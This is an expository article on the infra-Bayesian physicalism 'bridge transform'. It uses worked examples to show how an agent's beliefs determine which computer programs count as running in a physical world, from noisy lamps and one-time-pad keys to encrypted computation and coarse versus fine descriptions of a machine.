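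The calculation does not settle on 0.5 because two different mechanisms could produce this lamp. In one, a hidden coin makes the lamp ignore the program half the time. In the other, the lamp receives the output every time but sometimes garbles it, with an error rate of 0.2 for output 0 and 0.3 for output 1. Both mechanisms give the same probabilities of dark and lit, so the two are indistinguishable under the hypothesis.

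A description that also recorded the coin would still give an overlap of 0.5. One that recorded whether an error had occurred would give an overlap of 0, since a dark lamp means output 0 if there was no error and output 1 if there was. The agent can guarantee 0.5 from the lamp's colour alone. An agent that loses 1 if the program is unrealized and nothing otherwise has an expected loss of 0.5, because it evaluates losses under the worst member.

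Kosoy told Filan, more simply, that how likely the program is to be running depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Proposition 2.6 supports this for the smallest possible probability. The largest is 1, as it is under every physicalist hypothesis.

### From identical traces to disjoint ones

If ϕ(0) and ϕ(1) are identical, the overlap is 1, and so is the upper probability that the program is unrealized. The lower probability that it is realized is therefore 0. The upper probability that it is realized is still 1, so the agent has no information about whether the program runs. If the two distributions are disjoint, meaning that no physical state is possible under both, the overlap is 0. No member of the transform then assigns any probability to the program being unrealized, so the program certainly runs.

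The two outputs can leave disjoint traces even when each trace is random. Suppose the program controls a die instead of a lamp. Output 0 produces a random even number, and output 1 produces a random odd one. The number on the die is unpredictable even to someone who knows the output, but it always reveals the output, so the program is realized with certainty.

Most traces lie in between, and combining several of them changes the bound. Suppose the program drives several lamps like the noisy one, with independent errors. A physical state now specifies which lamps are lit, and the same formula applies.

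| Trace | Overlap | Realized with probability at least |
|---|---|---|
| a lamp lit half the time whatever the output | 1 | 0 |
| one noisy lamp | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| two noisy lamps | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| the earlier misfiring lamp | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| ten noisy lamps | about 0.08 | about 0.92 |
| one reliable lamp | 0 | 1 |

Adding more noisy lamps brings the overlap closer to 0 but never all the way, since any pattern of lit and dark lamps remains possible under both outputs. A second reliable lamp adds nothing to the first. This agrees with what Kosoy told Filan, that the theory does not count how many times a world runs a program. The program runs, or it does not, or the hypothesis gives it some probability of running. Ten noisy lamps give a smaller overlap than one because together they are better evidence of the output.

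### Traces that grow closer together

The bound changes gradually in these examples. If output 0 lights a lamp with probability 0.5 and output 1 lights it with probability 0.5 + ε, the overlap is 1 − ε, and as ε shrinks to 0, the upper probability that the program is unrealized rises smoothly to 1. More generally, Br(Θ) is a continuous function of Θ for all hypotheses on finite sets (Proposition 2.17). Two ultracontributions are close here if they give nearly the same expectation to every function with values between 0 and 1. So if the error in an agent's probabilities is small enough, its answers about which programs run will be only slightly wrong.

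The proof breaks the transform into simpler operations and shows that each is continuous. The intersection step uses finiteness most clearly. It arises because a contribution has to pass the test for every map s. Suppose two ultracontributions each change by at most ε. Take a contribution that belonged to both, and subtract ε from its mass at every point, or remove all the mass where there is less than ε. The result belongs to both of the changed sets, since each contains everything smaller than its members. It differs from the original by at most ε times the number of points, which gives no bound if there are infinitely many points.

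Continuity fails when Φ is continuous. Let the trace be the position of a pointer on a scale from 0 to 1. Output 0 leaves the pointer at 0, and output 1 leaves it at 1/n. For every finite n, the two positions differ, so the distributions are disjoint and the program is certainly realized. In the limit, both outputs leave the pointer at 0, so the distributions are identical and the program may be unrealized. The upper probability that the program is unrealized is therefore 0 for every finite n but 1 in the limit.

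The total variation distance between the two pointer distributions is 1 at every step before the limit, but the hypotheses still converge, because moving mass a short way on a continuous scale is a small change under the usual measure of closeness. A finite Φ has no sequence of ever-closer positions, so the jump cannot arise this way. Blurring the pointer would also remove the jump. If each reading is spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, two intervals offset by 0.05 overlap by half, and the overlap rises smoothly to 1 as the offset shrinks to 0. The discontinuity depends on traces of unlimited precision, which is a reason to consider it a limited defect. It is still awkward for a theory meant to cover physics, where positions are usually real numbers.

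Kosoy and Appel wrote that a weaker property, Scott-continuity, "still appears to hold in the infinite case". A map between ordered sets is Scott-continuous if it preserves the limits of families that only move upwards in the order. If sharper beliefs are higher in the order, then as beliefs narrow step by step, Θ₁ ⊇ Θ₂ ⊇ …, towards their intersection Θ, their transforms would narrow towards Br(Θ). Kosoy and Appel gave no proof, and none seems to have been published since.

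For a finite Γ, however, the claim about narrowing beliefs follows almost immediately from Definition 1.1 as it stands. A contribution belongs to every Br(Θₙ) if and only if, for each map s, the result of the procedure belongs to every Θₙ. Since Θ is the intersection of the Θₙ, each result then belongs to Θ, so the contribution belongs to Br(Θ).

The pointer is not a counterexample because its beliefs don't narrow. The belief that output 1 leaves the pointer at exactly 1/n excludes 1/(n+1), its position under the next belief. In a narrowing sequence, output 1 would leave the pointer somewhere between 0 and 1/n. Each of these beliefs allows both outputs to leave it at 0, so the upper probability that the program is unrealized is 1 at every step and in the limit. The property fails for beliefs that widen. If output 1 may leave the pointer at any of 1, 1/2, …, 1/n, the program is certainly realized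 for every n, but the closed set that these beliefs approach also allows the position 0, so the program may be unrealized in the limit.

The problem is harder with infinitely many programs, because Γ is then infinite and Definition 1.1 itself needs revision. Kosoy first expected that knowing which computational universes are close to one another would be enough, but found that this "runs into problems". In January 2023 she proposed a structure that allows only maps in which each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, an article on a formal language for infra-Bayesian beliefs, reports a similar difficulty with certain maps that lack continuity, and none of the mathematical settings considered as a repair worked.

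## A program whose answer is already known

In the lamp examples so far, the agent had no idea what the program outputs. If the agent already knows the output, the lamp makes no difference. Suppose a program computes 2+2 and outputs a single digit, so Γ has ten computational universes, one for each digit. Suppose also that the agent is certain the output is 4, so no member of its hypothesis Θ has mass on any other digit. The bridge transform then always gives the program as realized, even if Φ has only one physical state and nothing in the world could vary with the answer.

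To see why, suppose that some member of Br(Θ) put a mass of 0.1 on (4, {4, 5}, x), leaving open whether the sum is 4 or 5. The constant map to 5 moves this mass to (5, {4, 5}, x). The mass is not deleted, because 5 belongs to the manifest set, so Θ would need a member with at least 0.1 on (5, x), and it has none. The same argument rules out every digit except 4, so the only manifest set left is {4}.

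Proposition 2.7 generalizes this to any hypothesis Θ. The support of Θ is the set of pairs (y, x) to which at least one member of Θ gives positive mass. If some member of Br(Θ) gives positive mass to (y, α, x), then (y′, x) is in the support of Θ for every y′ in α. The proof is the same as above, with the constant map to y′ replacing the constant map to 5.

For point masses, this limit on manifest sets followed directly from the definition. Proposition 2.7 extends it to every member of the transform. So although the crude method of checking which outputs survive failed for the misfiring lamp, the transform never allows a larger manifest set than that method does. It may allow the set that method allows for only part of the mass.

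An agent can also be certain of a fact that doesn't determine a program's full output. Let F be the set of computational universes in which that fact holds. If Θ has mass only on universes in F, every manifest set is a subset of F, so the world always contains the fact. For example, if an agent knows that a test for primes and a test for composites can't both answer yes, it will find this fact in every world, even if neither program is realized there. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* relies on this difference between partial and full knowledge. A person can tell that an experience would be unpleasant without anyone running the detailed computation of their brain having it. An agent that wants to avoid causing such an experience could use rough reasoning to narrow down the result without running a full simulation.

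### Why one probability distribution is not enough

Kosoy has written that if the hypothesis is an ordinary probability distribution, the transform degenerates and, "more or less, all programs are always running". A fair coin example shows why, and why the claim needs the qualifier "more or less". Kosoy and Appel do not work out this example, but it follows directly from the four inequalities for a one-bit program.

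Let an agent give each output a probability of exactly 0.5, and let there be one physical state, which we can leave out of the notation. Θ then contains every contribution (a, b) with a ≤ 0.5 and b ≤ 0.5. As before, r₀ and r₁ are the realized masses for the two outputs, and we write n for the total unrealized mass, n₀ + n₁. The constant maps require

r₀ + n ≤ 0.5 and r₁ + n ≤ 0.5.

Adding these gives r₀ + r₁ + 2n ≤ 1. Since the total mass is r₀ + r₁ + n, this is the same as

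total mass + n ≤ 1.

If the total mass is 1, n must be 0, so every full-mass member of the transform puts all its mass on realized sets. A member with less mass can put some on unrealized sets. For example, the contribution with 0.5 on (0, {0, 1}) and nothing elsewhere passes all four tests, because each map leaves 0.5 on one output. The program is unrealized throughout this contribution. We can't complete it to a full-mass member, since any added mass would break one of the two inequalities above.

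The half-mass member affects decisions only when an unrealized program is more than twice as bad as a realized one. Suppose an agent loses 1 if the program is unrealized and 0.8 if it is realized. The expected loss is 0.8 under the full-mass member and 0.5 under the half-mass member. The agent uses the worse of the two, so it evaluates its situation as if the program certainly ran. If the loss for a realized program is only 0.2, the half-mass member is worse and the expected loss is 0.5.

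The result for full-mass members holds for any single distribution, however many programs and physical states there are. The identity map turns such a member into a contribution of mass 1 that lies below the distribution, so the two must be equal. Suppose some of the mass sits on (y, α, x), and α also contains another universe y′. The map that sends y to y′ and fixes every other universe adds this mass to the mass already on (y′, x). The sum then exceeds the probability of (y′, x), which is not allowed. So α contains only y, and every program is realized.

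A world with only one physical state contains no trace of anything, so we would like the transform to allow a substantial probability that the program is not running. How much it can allow depends on the agent's Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the agent believes that output 0 has a probability between 0.3 and 0.6, the constant maps require r₀ + n ≤ 0.6 and r₁ + n ≤ 0.7. Adding these shows that the total mass plus n is at most 1.3, so n can be as large as 0.3 in a member with total mass 1. The same calculation works for the other beliefs.

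| Probability of output 0 | Most unrealized mass in a full-mass member | Upper probability that the program is unrealized |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle column is the width of the interval in the first column. In this respect, an agent that treats an unknown bit as a fair coin is no better off than one that knows the bit.

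Certainty is the extreme case of a more general effect. For any Φ, the constant map to 1 limits the total unrealized mass to the upper probability of output 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 if a particular 100-digit number is prime. About one in 230 such numbers is prime, so an agent might give "prime" an upper probability of 0.005 without doing any calculation on the number. Under the transform, the program is then realized with probability at least 0.995 in any world. To ask sensibly whether the world tests this number, the agent has to leave the answer open rather than use the frequency of primes as its probability.

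Kosoy told Filan that Knightian uncertainty about a computation also lets an agent build counterfactuals about it, and that these too go wrong under a single distribution. Suppose a program's output is the agent's own decision, with a loss of 3 for output 1 and 10 for output 0, and the agent gives output 1 a probability of 0.9. Restricting the belief to output 1 leaves a mass of 0.9 and an expected loss of 2.7. Restricting it to output 0 leaves a mass of 0.1 and an expected loss of 1. The worse decision looks better only because the agent thought it unlikely. The missing mass behaves like a chance of reaching "Nirvana", the infra-Bayesian name for an outcome with the best possible result. Under total uncertainty, the belief is a set of distributions, and each restriction leaves members with full mass, so the expected losses are 3 and 10.

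Kosoy is not surprised that the theory needs such beliefs. An agent inside the universe can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself, so it can't expect its hypotheses to include a fully specified distribution that is true.

### Learning a fact and dropping a program

Knowledge of programs strongly affects the transform, but by Proposition 2.14 the result does not depend on whether the agent uses that knowledge before or after applying the transform. An agent that learns a fact F can restrict Θ to the universes in F and then apply the transform. It gets the same set of contributions if it applies the transform first, then deletes all mass on triples whose y lies outside F and replaces each manifest set α with α ∩ F. The proposition also allows the agent to remove the universes outside F from Γ altogether.

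The lamp that lights when the outputs of P and Q differ is a small example. With total uncertainty about the outputs, the largest manifest set for a lit lamp is {01, 10}, under which neither program is realized. Now the agent learns that Q outputs 0, so F is {00, 10}. If it restricts to F first, the only universe left with a lit lamp is 10, so the manifest set is {10}. If it transforms first, it then deletes the mass with y = 01 and trims {01, 10} to {10}. Either way, both programs are now realized, and the lit lamp shows that P outputs 1, whereas before it showed only that the outputs differed.

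If a program's output is a known function of other programs' outputs, we can leave that program out, apply the transform, and fill in its output afterwards (Proposition 2.15). Take the noisy lamp with an overlap of 0.5 and add a second program, N, which always outputs the opposite of P. Γ grows from two universes to four, but only 01 and 10 are possible. Working with P alone, we check 4 maps instead of 256, then replace every 0 in the result with 01 and every 1 with 10. N is realized exactly when P is, and the upper probability that they are unrealized is still 0.5.

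A program we leave out may be realized even when some of the programs it depends on are not. Suppose a third program outputs 1 only if P and Q both do, and a reliable lamp shows that P outputs 0. The manifest set {00, 01} does not determine Q's output, but the third program outputs 0 in both universes, so it is realized.

Both propositions concern what the agent knows, so two people who know different things can reach different conclusions. Suppose two programs test the same number for primality by different methods, and a reliable lamp shows the output of the first. Someone who has proved that the methods always agree can drop the second program and will find both realized, while someone who has no proof and regards the two outputs as unrelated will be sure only that the first is realized.

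### Are manifest facts objective?

Kosoy and Appel raise the resulting objection themselves. A physicalist hypothesis is supposed to take a bird's-eye view, yet any fact that is certain under Θ is also manifest under Θ, and Θ appears to be just some agent's beliefs. For someone who knew the output of every program in R, all of those programs would be realized in every conceivable world, so the transform would not distinguish between worlds.

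Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world. If an agent has learned that F is true, its memory is part of the physical state, so the world contains F. A physical state normally covers a whole history, so it doesn't matter when the agent learned F. They add that a second agent, who knows that the first is a rational physicalist, must agree that F is manifest if the first learns it. They conclude only that manifest facts are "possibly" objective in some sense.

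The lamp calculations make the second half of this reply more exact by showing that the two agents agree to the extent that the second trusts the first's arithmetic. Suppose the second agent is totally uncertain about a one-bit program, but knows that the first agent has worked out the answer correctly and remembers it. To the second agent, that memory is a reliable lamp, so the program is realized. If the first agent gets the answer wrong one time in ten, whichever answer is right, the overlap is 0.2 and the second agent can be sure of realization only with probability 0.8.

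*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later built a similar idea into its definition of a computationalist hypothesis, which is a belief on elΓ that is closed under changes to outputs, as the results of the transform are. Such a hypothesis therefore can't imply that 7×9 is 63 unless the world contains that computation. The definition requires every hypothesis to link knowledge to manifest facts, but it doesn't show that two agents with different hypotheses will come to agree.

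The reply works well for an agent that has calculated something, because its memory would have been different if the answer had been different. It does not work for the agent that guessed "composite" from the frequency of primes. That agent would have made the same guess if the number had been prime, so its memory gives no evidence about the output, and a second agent with total uncertainty about the program would have no reason to call the program realized. The reply also does not cover a mistaken agent. An agent that is certain that 7×9 is 62 will find this "fact" in every world it considers, although no correct calculation could have put it there.

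An agent can also consider a hypothesis about a lifeless universe, which does not contain the agent. It still applies its knowledge of 2+2 to that hypothesis, so the transform gives the sum as realized there, even though the agent's memory is not in that universe to justify this. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can "more or less" ignore a world in which it does not exist, since its decisions have no effect there. That makes the problem less important in practice, but it doesn't settle whether such a world runs the program.

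When one person knows more than the other, their answers differ in precision but don't contradict each other. The better-informed person's belief is a subset of the other's, so by Proposition 2.9 its transform is also a subset of the other's transform. In the example of the lamp that lights when P and Q differ, the person who doesn't know Q's output considers it possible that P is realized but can't be sure. This compatibility depends on the fact that the original transform can't be used to conclude that a program is not running. Under Ogren's revision, the less informed person can conclude that P is not running while the other is certain that it is.

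Kosoy and Appel suggested looking for agreement theorems for physicalist agents, which would give conditions under which such agents must agree about which facts are manifest. The model for such results is Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly hold different probabilities for an event. Kosoy and Appel saw no clear way to approach the problem, but they thought it important for AI alignment, because a user and an AI system that share a loss function over outputs and manifest sets may still want different things if they disagree about what is manifest. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on the theory's open problems. Solutions have since appeared for some of them, including how to treat quantum mechanics, but no agreement theorem for manifest facts seems to have been published.

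## An output scrambled by a key

The lamps so far showed a program's output, sometimes with errors. A physical trace can also depend entirely on the output and still give no information about it, if something else scrambles it. Let program P output a bit y, let k be another bit, the key, and let the physical state be the bit x, the exclusive-or of y and k, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Knowing k is enough to recover y from x. Anyone who regards k as a fair coin toss unconnected with y learns nothing about y from x, which is why cryptographers use this scheme, the one-time pad. Whether P is realized depends on where the key comes from and whether the world contains a record of it.

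### A key that leaves no trace

If the agent knows that the key is 0, it knows that x equals y, and its hypothesis Θ₁ is total uncertainty over the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), with the output written first. If it knows that the key is 1, its hypothesis Θ₂ is total uncertainty over (0, 1) and (1, 0). P is certainly realized in both cases, because x works like a reliable lamp, although under Θ₂ the lamp shows the opposite of the output.

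Now let a fair coin choose the key, and let the coin leave no trace in the physical state. The new hypothesis is the mixture ½Θ₁ + ½Θ₂, which consists of all contributions ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ with θ₁ in Θ₁ and θ₂ in Θ₂. Its members are the contributions with at most 0.5 of their mass on pairs of equal bits and at most 0.5 on pairs of unequal bits. Kosoy and Appel use this example to show that P may no longer be realized. The following contribution proves it:

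| Output, manifest set, x | Mass |
|---|---|
| (0, {0, 1}, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0, {0, 1}, 1) | 0.5 |

A map that sends 0 to 0 leaves 0.5 on each of (0, 0) and (0, 1), and a map that sends 0 to 1 leaves 0.5 on each of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both results have half their mass on equal bits and half on unequal bits, so both belong to the mixture. The contribution is therefore in the transform. It has total mass 1 and P is unrealized throughout, so the upper probability that P is unrealized is 1. The same contribution with output 1 in place of 0 would also work.

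A biased key hides the output less well than a fair one. Suppose the key is 1 with probability q, where q is at most ½. The constant maps limit the unrealized mass to q at each value of x, so the upper probability that P is unrealized is 2q. If q is 0.1, P is realized with probability at least 0.8.

Θ₁ and Θ₂ each leave the output open, and the mixture is a weaker belief than one that requires the same output in both. It therefore also contains the contribution with 0.5 on (0, 0) and 0.5 on (1, 0), in which the output always equals the key and x is always 0. If we attach the manifest set {0, 1} to all of this mass, the constant map to 0 moves all of it to (0, 0), where the mixture allows only 0.5. With x fixed at 0, each output has an upper probability of 0.5, so this is again the agent that treats an unknown bit as a fair coin. P is realized in every full-mass member of the transform in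 which x is certainly 0.

### Mixing beliefs before or after the transform

We can also apply the transform to Θ₁ and Θ₂ separately and mix the results. By Proposition 2.12, for any two hypotheses on the same Γ and Φ and any p between 0 and 1,

p Br(Θ₁) + (1 − p) Br(Θ₂) ⊆ Br(pΘ₁ + (1 − p)Θ₂).

To prove this, we take θ₁ from Br(Θ₁) and θ₂ from Br(Θ₂). Their mixture satisfies the support condition because both of them do. For any map s, moving, deleting and forgetting are linear, so applying the procedure to the mixture gives the same mixture of the results for θ₁ and θ₂. Those results are in Θ₁ and Θ₂ respectively, so their mixture is in pΘ₁ + (1 − p)Θ₂.

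The upper probability that a program is unrealized is therefore at least as high when we mix first as when we transform first, so mixing can lose information about what the world runs but can't add any. For the fair-coin key, this probability is 1 if we mix first and 0 if we transform first.

### A key on record

Suppose the world also contains a record of the key. A physical state is then a pair (x, k). States with k = 0 are possible only under Θ₁ and states with k = 1 only under Θ₂, so no state is possible under both hypotheses.

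The contribution from the table now has 0.5 on the state (0, 0) and 0.5 on the state (1, 1). The constant map to 1 leaves half the mass on output 1 with x = 0 and k = 0. This is impossible because a key of 0 means x equals the output, so the contribution fails. The pair (x, k) determines y, and P is again certainly realized.

Proposition 2.13 generalizes this. If Θ₁ and Θ₂ have disjoint state spaces Φ₁ and Φ₂, the inclusion in Proposition 2.12 becomes an equality. We only need to show that every θ in the transform of the mixture is itself a mixture of a member of Br(Θ₁) and a member of Br(Θ₂), with weights p and 1 − p. This is trivial if p is 0 or 1. Otherwise, let θ₁ be the part of θ on Φ₁ divided by p, and let θ₂ be the part on Φ₂ divided by 1 − p. A map s changes outputs but not physical states, so it moves no mass between Φ₁ and Φ₂. The part of the procedure's result on Φ₁ therefore comes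 only from θ₁. Because the whole result belongs to pΘ₁ + (1 − p)Θ₂, this part belongs to pΘ₁. Dividing by p shows that θ₁ passes the test for Θ₁, and the same argument works for θ₂.

### Hypotheses with different vocabularies

This equality settles how to treat an agent that is unsure which hypothesis is true. Let the agent give hypothesis Θᵢ the prior probability ζ(i). Each hypothesis has its own Φᵢ, so the agent can't simply average them. Definition 1.2 in Kosoy and Appel therefore transforms each hypothesis separately, forgets the physical state, and only then averages:

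Br(ζ⋉Θ) = ∑ᵢ ζ(i) · pr Br(Θᵢ),

where pr keeps only the pair (y, α), which all the hypotheses have in common.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.6 to a hypothesis in which a reliable lamp shows P's output, and 0.4 to a hypothesis about a cloud of gas in which nothing depends on P. The upper probability that P is unrealized is then 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Proposition 2.13 justifies transforming each hypothesis before mixing, as Definition 1.2 does. Mixing first can give a different answer, but not if we first put all the state spaces side by side in one large space, in which each state belongs to exactly one hypothesis. Transforming the mixture on that space gives the same result as Definition 1.2, so the transform of a prior is the ordinary transform of a single large hypothesis.

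The drawback is that the physical state counts as recording which hypothesis is true, even when the agent doesn't know. Suppose two agents both give each value of the key a probability of one half. One has a single hypothesis, in which a coin chooses the key and leaves no trace. The other has two hypotheses, one with a law of physics that fixes the key at 0 and one with a law that fixes it at 1. The first agent can't rule out that P is unrealized, while the second is certain that P is realized. The difference is defensible, because x determines the output under either of the second agent's laws, and the agent just doesn't know how to read it. But the conclusion about P then depends on whether we describe an unknown bit as chance within a world or as ignorance about which world is real, and it is hard to say how these descriptions differ for a single bit chosen once.

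### A key that another program computes

The key could also be the output z of a second program, Q, about which the agent is totally uncertain. A computational universe is now the pair of outputs yz, and x is the earlier lamp that lights when the outputs of P and Q differ. If x is 0, only 00 and 11 are possible, so by the support bound of Proposition 2.7 the manifest set can contain only those two universes. The point mass on (00, {00, 11}, 0) passes the test because the hypothesis allows mass 1 on either universe together with x = 0. Under this manifest set neither program is realized, but the world contains the fact that their outputs are equal.

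Either output could be 0 or 1, but the two can't vary independently, which is the entanglement that Kosoy and Appel describe. A third program that compared the two outputs would be realized, even though the first two programs are not.

When the key came from a coin, the largest manifest set was {0, 1}, so the world might contain no fact about programs at all. Here the world certainly contains one, and, as with the lit lamp, an agent that works out Q's output will find P realized too. If the key came from a coin that has left no trace, the agent can't find P realized by working out another program's output.

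Entanglement can also involve more than two programs. Let x be 0 when an even number of the three programs P, Q and S output 1. The largest manifest set for x = 0 is {000, 011, 101, 110}. It includes every combination of outputs for each pair of programs, so the world contains a fact about all three programs together but none about any two of them. If a lamp also shows the output of S, P and Q are still entangled with each other. If another lamp shows the output of Q as well, all three programs are realized.

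### Treating the key as mathematics or as physics

If we are interested only in P, there are three ways to deal with Q. We can treat its output z as mathematics, as we have just done. We can treat z as part of the physical state, as if it were written on the slip of paper. Or we can ignore z. Proposition 2.16 compares the resulting beliefs about P, its manifest set and x:

π Br_PQ(Θ) ⊆ pr Br_P(Θ) ⊆ Br_P(pr Θ).

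The subscripts show which programs' outputs count as mathematics. The map pr discards z after the transform in the middle term and before the transform in the last term. The map π fixes z at its true value, which turns a manifest set α for both programs into one for P alone, the set of all y′ for which y′z belongs to α.

We can compute all three for the scrambled output. With z as mathematics, the largest manifest set for x = 0 is {00, 11}. If the true universe is 00, fixing z at 0 leaves {0}, and if it is 11, fixing z at 1 leaves {1}. P is therefore realized once we fix z at its true value, although it may be unrealized under {00, 11}. With z as physics, the physical state (z, x) determines y, so P is realized too. In both cases the belief consists of all contributions on triples (y, {y}, x), so the first inclusion is an equality.

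The second inclusion is strict. If we ignore z, every combination of y and x is possible, since some value of z would produce it. This leaves total uncertainty about both bits, and the transform of this hypothesis includes the point mass on (0, {0, 1}, 0), in which P is unrealized. Because the agent assigns no probabilities to the key, the unrealized mass at x = 0 can be 1, whereas it could not exceed 0.5 for the coin key.

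The first inclusion can be strict in other cases. Suppose the world contains no trace of either program, and the agent is totally uncertain about P but treats Q's output as a fair coin toss unconnected with P's.

| Treatment of z | Upper probability that P is unrealized: scrambled output | No trace, Q's output as a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| as mathematics, then fixed at its true value | 0 | 0.5 |
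| as physics | 0 | 1 |
| ignored | 1 | 1 |

The value 0.5 in the last column comes from a map that sends 00 and 10 to 00, and 01 and 11 to 11. This map makes P's output equal to Q's, contrary to the agent's belief that they are unconnected, so no more than half the mass can be unrealized. If z is part of the physical state, a map can change only y, and must change it in the same way whatever z is, so this test disappears. Every map on P's output alone corresponds to a map on both outputs that leaves z unchanged, but not every map on both outputs corresponds to a map on P's output alone. Treating z as mathematics therefore imposes every test that treating it as physics does, and more. The extra test is of the kind that Szűcs doubted, because it makes one program's new output depend on another's old one. The second inclusion holds because forgetting part of the physical state can only lose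 information about programs.

### Encrypted computations

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program on encrypted inputs and return an encrypted result without ever having the key. It became feasible in principle after a discovery by Craig Gentry in 2009 (Hayes 2012). Philosophers have asked whether a mind encrypted in this way would be conscious. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, published in October 2025 under the name jessicata, builds on a thought experiment by Scott Aaronson and concludes that such a mind probably would be. The essay argues that if an ordinary digital mind can be conscious, encrypting it with the key close by only adds another layer of software. Moving the key away a centimetre at a time should make no difference, and neither should destroying it once it is a light-year away. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness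 cannot be simulated* (2020) starts from a simplified version of the same technique and concludes the opposite, that no algorithm can generate experiences indistinguishable from those of a particular human being.

The bridge transform tests only whether the world contains a program's output, not whether anyone is conscious. jessicata argues that destroying the key changes nothing, and the same is true of the transform's result, because a physical state covers a whole history, including the time when the key existed. The transform can also count the program as realized if nobody ever wrote the key down. In jessicata's argument, the encrypted state still determines what the mind experiences, although working this out would take infeasibly long, and Definition 1.1 sets no limit on computing time. However, an agent that can't break the encryption is in the same position as one that doesn't know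 Q's output. The key is the result of a search the agent can't carry out, and the agent can be sure only that the encrypted program and the search are entangled.

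## The same machine described coarsely and finely

P was certainly realized when the world contained a record of the key, and could be unrealized when it did not. Whether P is realized therefore depends on how much of the world a physical state describes, and we can usually describe the same world in more or less detail. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider two hypotheses that agree, one about macroscopic objects and one about atoms. They expect the more detailed hypothesis to give a more precise answer about which programs the world runs, without contradicting the answer from the less detailed one.

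### One computer, two state spaces

Suppose a computer keeps the output of a one-bit program P in a memory cell, as a low voltage for 0 and a high voltage for 1. Its casing is warm with probability 0.9 and cool with probability 0.1, whatever P outputs. A fine description records both the casing and the voltage, so Φ₂ has four states:

| | cool, low | cool, high | warm, low | warm, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
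| P outputs 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| P outputs 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

A coarse description records only the casing, so Φ₁ = {cool, warm}. The coarse-graining map t from Φ₂ to Φ₁ drops the voltage, sending both "warm, low" and "warm, high" to "warm". Let Θ be the fine belief, with total uncertainty about the output. We write t∗ for the pushforward that applies t to the physical state and changes nothing else, so t∗Θ is the coarse belief.

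No fine state is possible under both outputs, so P is certainly realized under Θ. In the coarse belief, both rows of the table become 0.1 for cool and 0.9 for warm, so the upper probability that P is unrealized is 1. One member of Br(t∗Θ) that attains this value has mass 0.1 on (0, {0, 1}, cool) and 0.9 on (0, {0, 1}, warm).

These answers are compatible because knowing about the casing isn't enough to tell whether the computer runs P, but knowing about the memory is.

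### Coarsening before or after the transform

Proposition 2.10 states the general relation. For any belief Θ on Γ×Φ₂ and any map t from Φ₂ to Φ₁,

t∗Br(Θ) ⊆ Br(t∗Θ).

On the left we transform the fine belief and then forget the detail. On the right we forget the detail first.

To prove this, take any θ in Br(Θ). Its coarsened version t∗θ satisfies the support condition, because t changes neither y nor α. For the map condition, let s be any map from Γ to Γ. No step of the test procedure depends on the physical state, so we get the same result whether we coarsen before or after the procedure. Applying the procedure to θ gives a member of Θ, and coarsening that member gives a member of t∗Θ. So t∗θ passes the test for every s. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* gives the same argument in terms of expectations, by applying Lemma 1 to test functions that depend on the fine state only through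 t.

The inclusion is strict for the computer, because every member of t∗Br(Θ) has only the manifest sets {0} and {1}, while Br(t∗Θ) also has members with the manifest set {0, 1}. An agent that applies the transform and then drops the memory, keeping only the casing, still knows that P is realized, but it loses this knowledge if it drops the memory first.

Proposition 2.10 and the formula for noisy traces together imply that coarsening never increases the total variation distance between two distributions. This is a standard fact of probability theory, so the transform is consistent here with the usual idea that discarding data can't make two possibilities easier to tell apart.

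*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) derives the second inclusion of Proposition 2.16 as a corollary in its second appendix of proofs. If a program's output z is part of the physical state, ignoring it is a coarse-graining map that sends (z, x) to x.

### Renaming the physical states

Suppose t is one-to-one, so that it only gives each physical state a new name. Proposition 2.10 then holds in both directions. Applied to t, it gives t∗Br(Θ) ⊆ Br(t∗Θ). Applied to the inverse of t and the renamed belief t∗Θ, it shows that undoing the renaming in Br(t∗Θ) gives a subset of Br(Θ). Renaming both sides of this second inclusion gives Br(t∗Θ) ⊆ t∗Br(Θ), and so

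t∗Br(Θ) = Br(t∗Θ).

A computer that stores 0 as a high voltage and 1 as a low one therefore realizes P just as much as the original. Listing the states in another order or encoding them as numbers also makes no difference. This matters for the argument that any object runs any program under a suitable labelling of its states.

The new names must not depend on the output of P. Suppose we replaced the voltage with a bit that is 0 when the voltage matches P's output and 1 when it does not. For this computer the bit would always be 0, and the bit and the casing together would give no information about P. The result does not apply to this replacement, because the new state depends on y as well as x and so is not given by a map from Φ₂ to another set of physical states.

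### Detail that reveals nothing new

A more detailed description does not always imply more computation. Suppose the casing is now warm with probability 0.7 if P outputs 0 and 0.9 if P outputs 1. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, so P is realized with probability at least 0.2. Now suppose a thermometer is attached that reports the state of the casing correctly nine times in ten. Its reading depends on P only through the state of the casing, so anyone who knows that state could produce readings with the right probabilities without running P, and the bound stays at 0.2.

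Proposition 2.11 covers such cases. It starts from a coarse belief Θ on Γ×Φ₁ and a rule Ξ that fills in the fine state from the coarse one. The rule must be consistent with t, so that filling in the detail and then coarsening returns the original state. Writing Ξ∗Θ for the belief with the detail filled in, and pr for the projection that keeps only (y, α), the proposition implies

pr Br(Ξ∗Θ) = pr Br(Θ).

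The belief about outputs and manifest sets is thus exactly the same with and without the extra detail.

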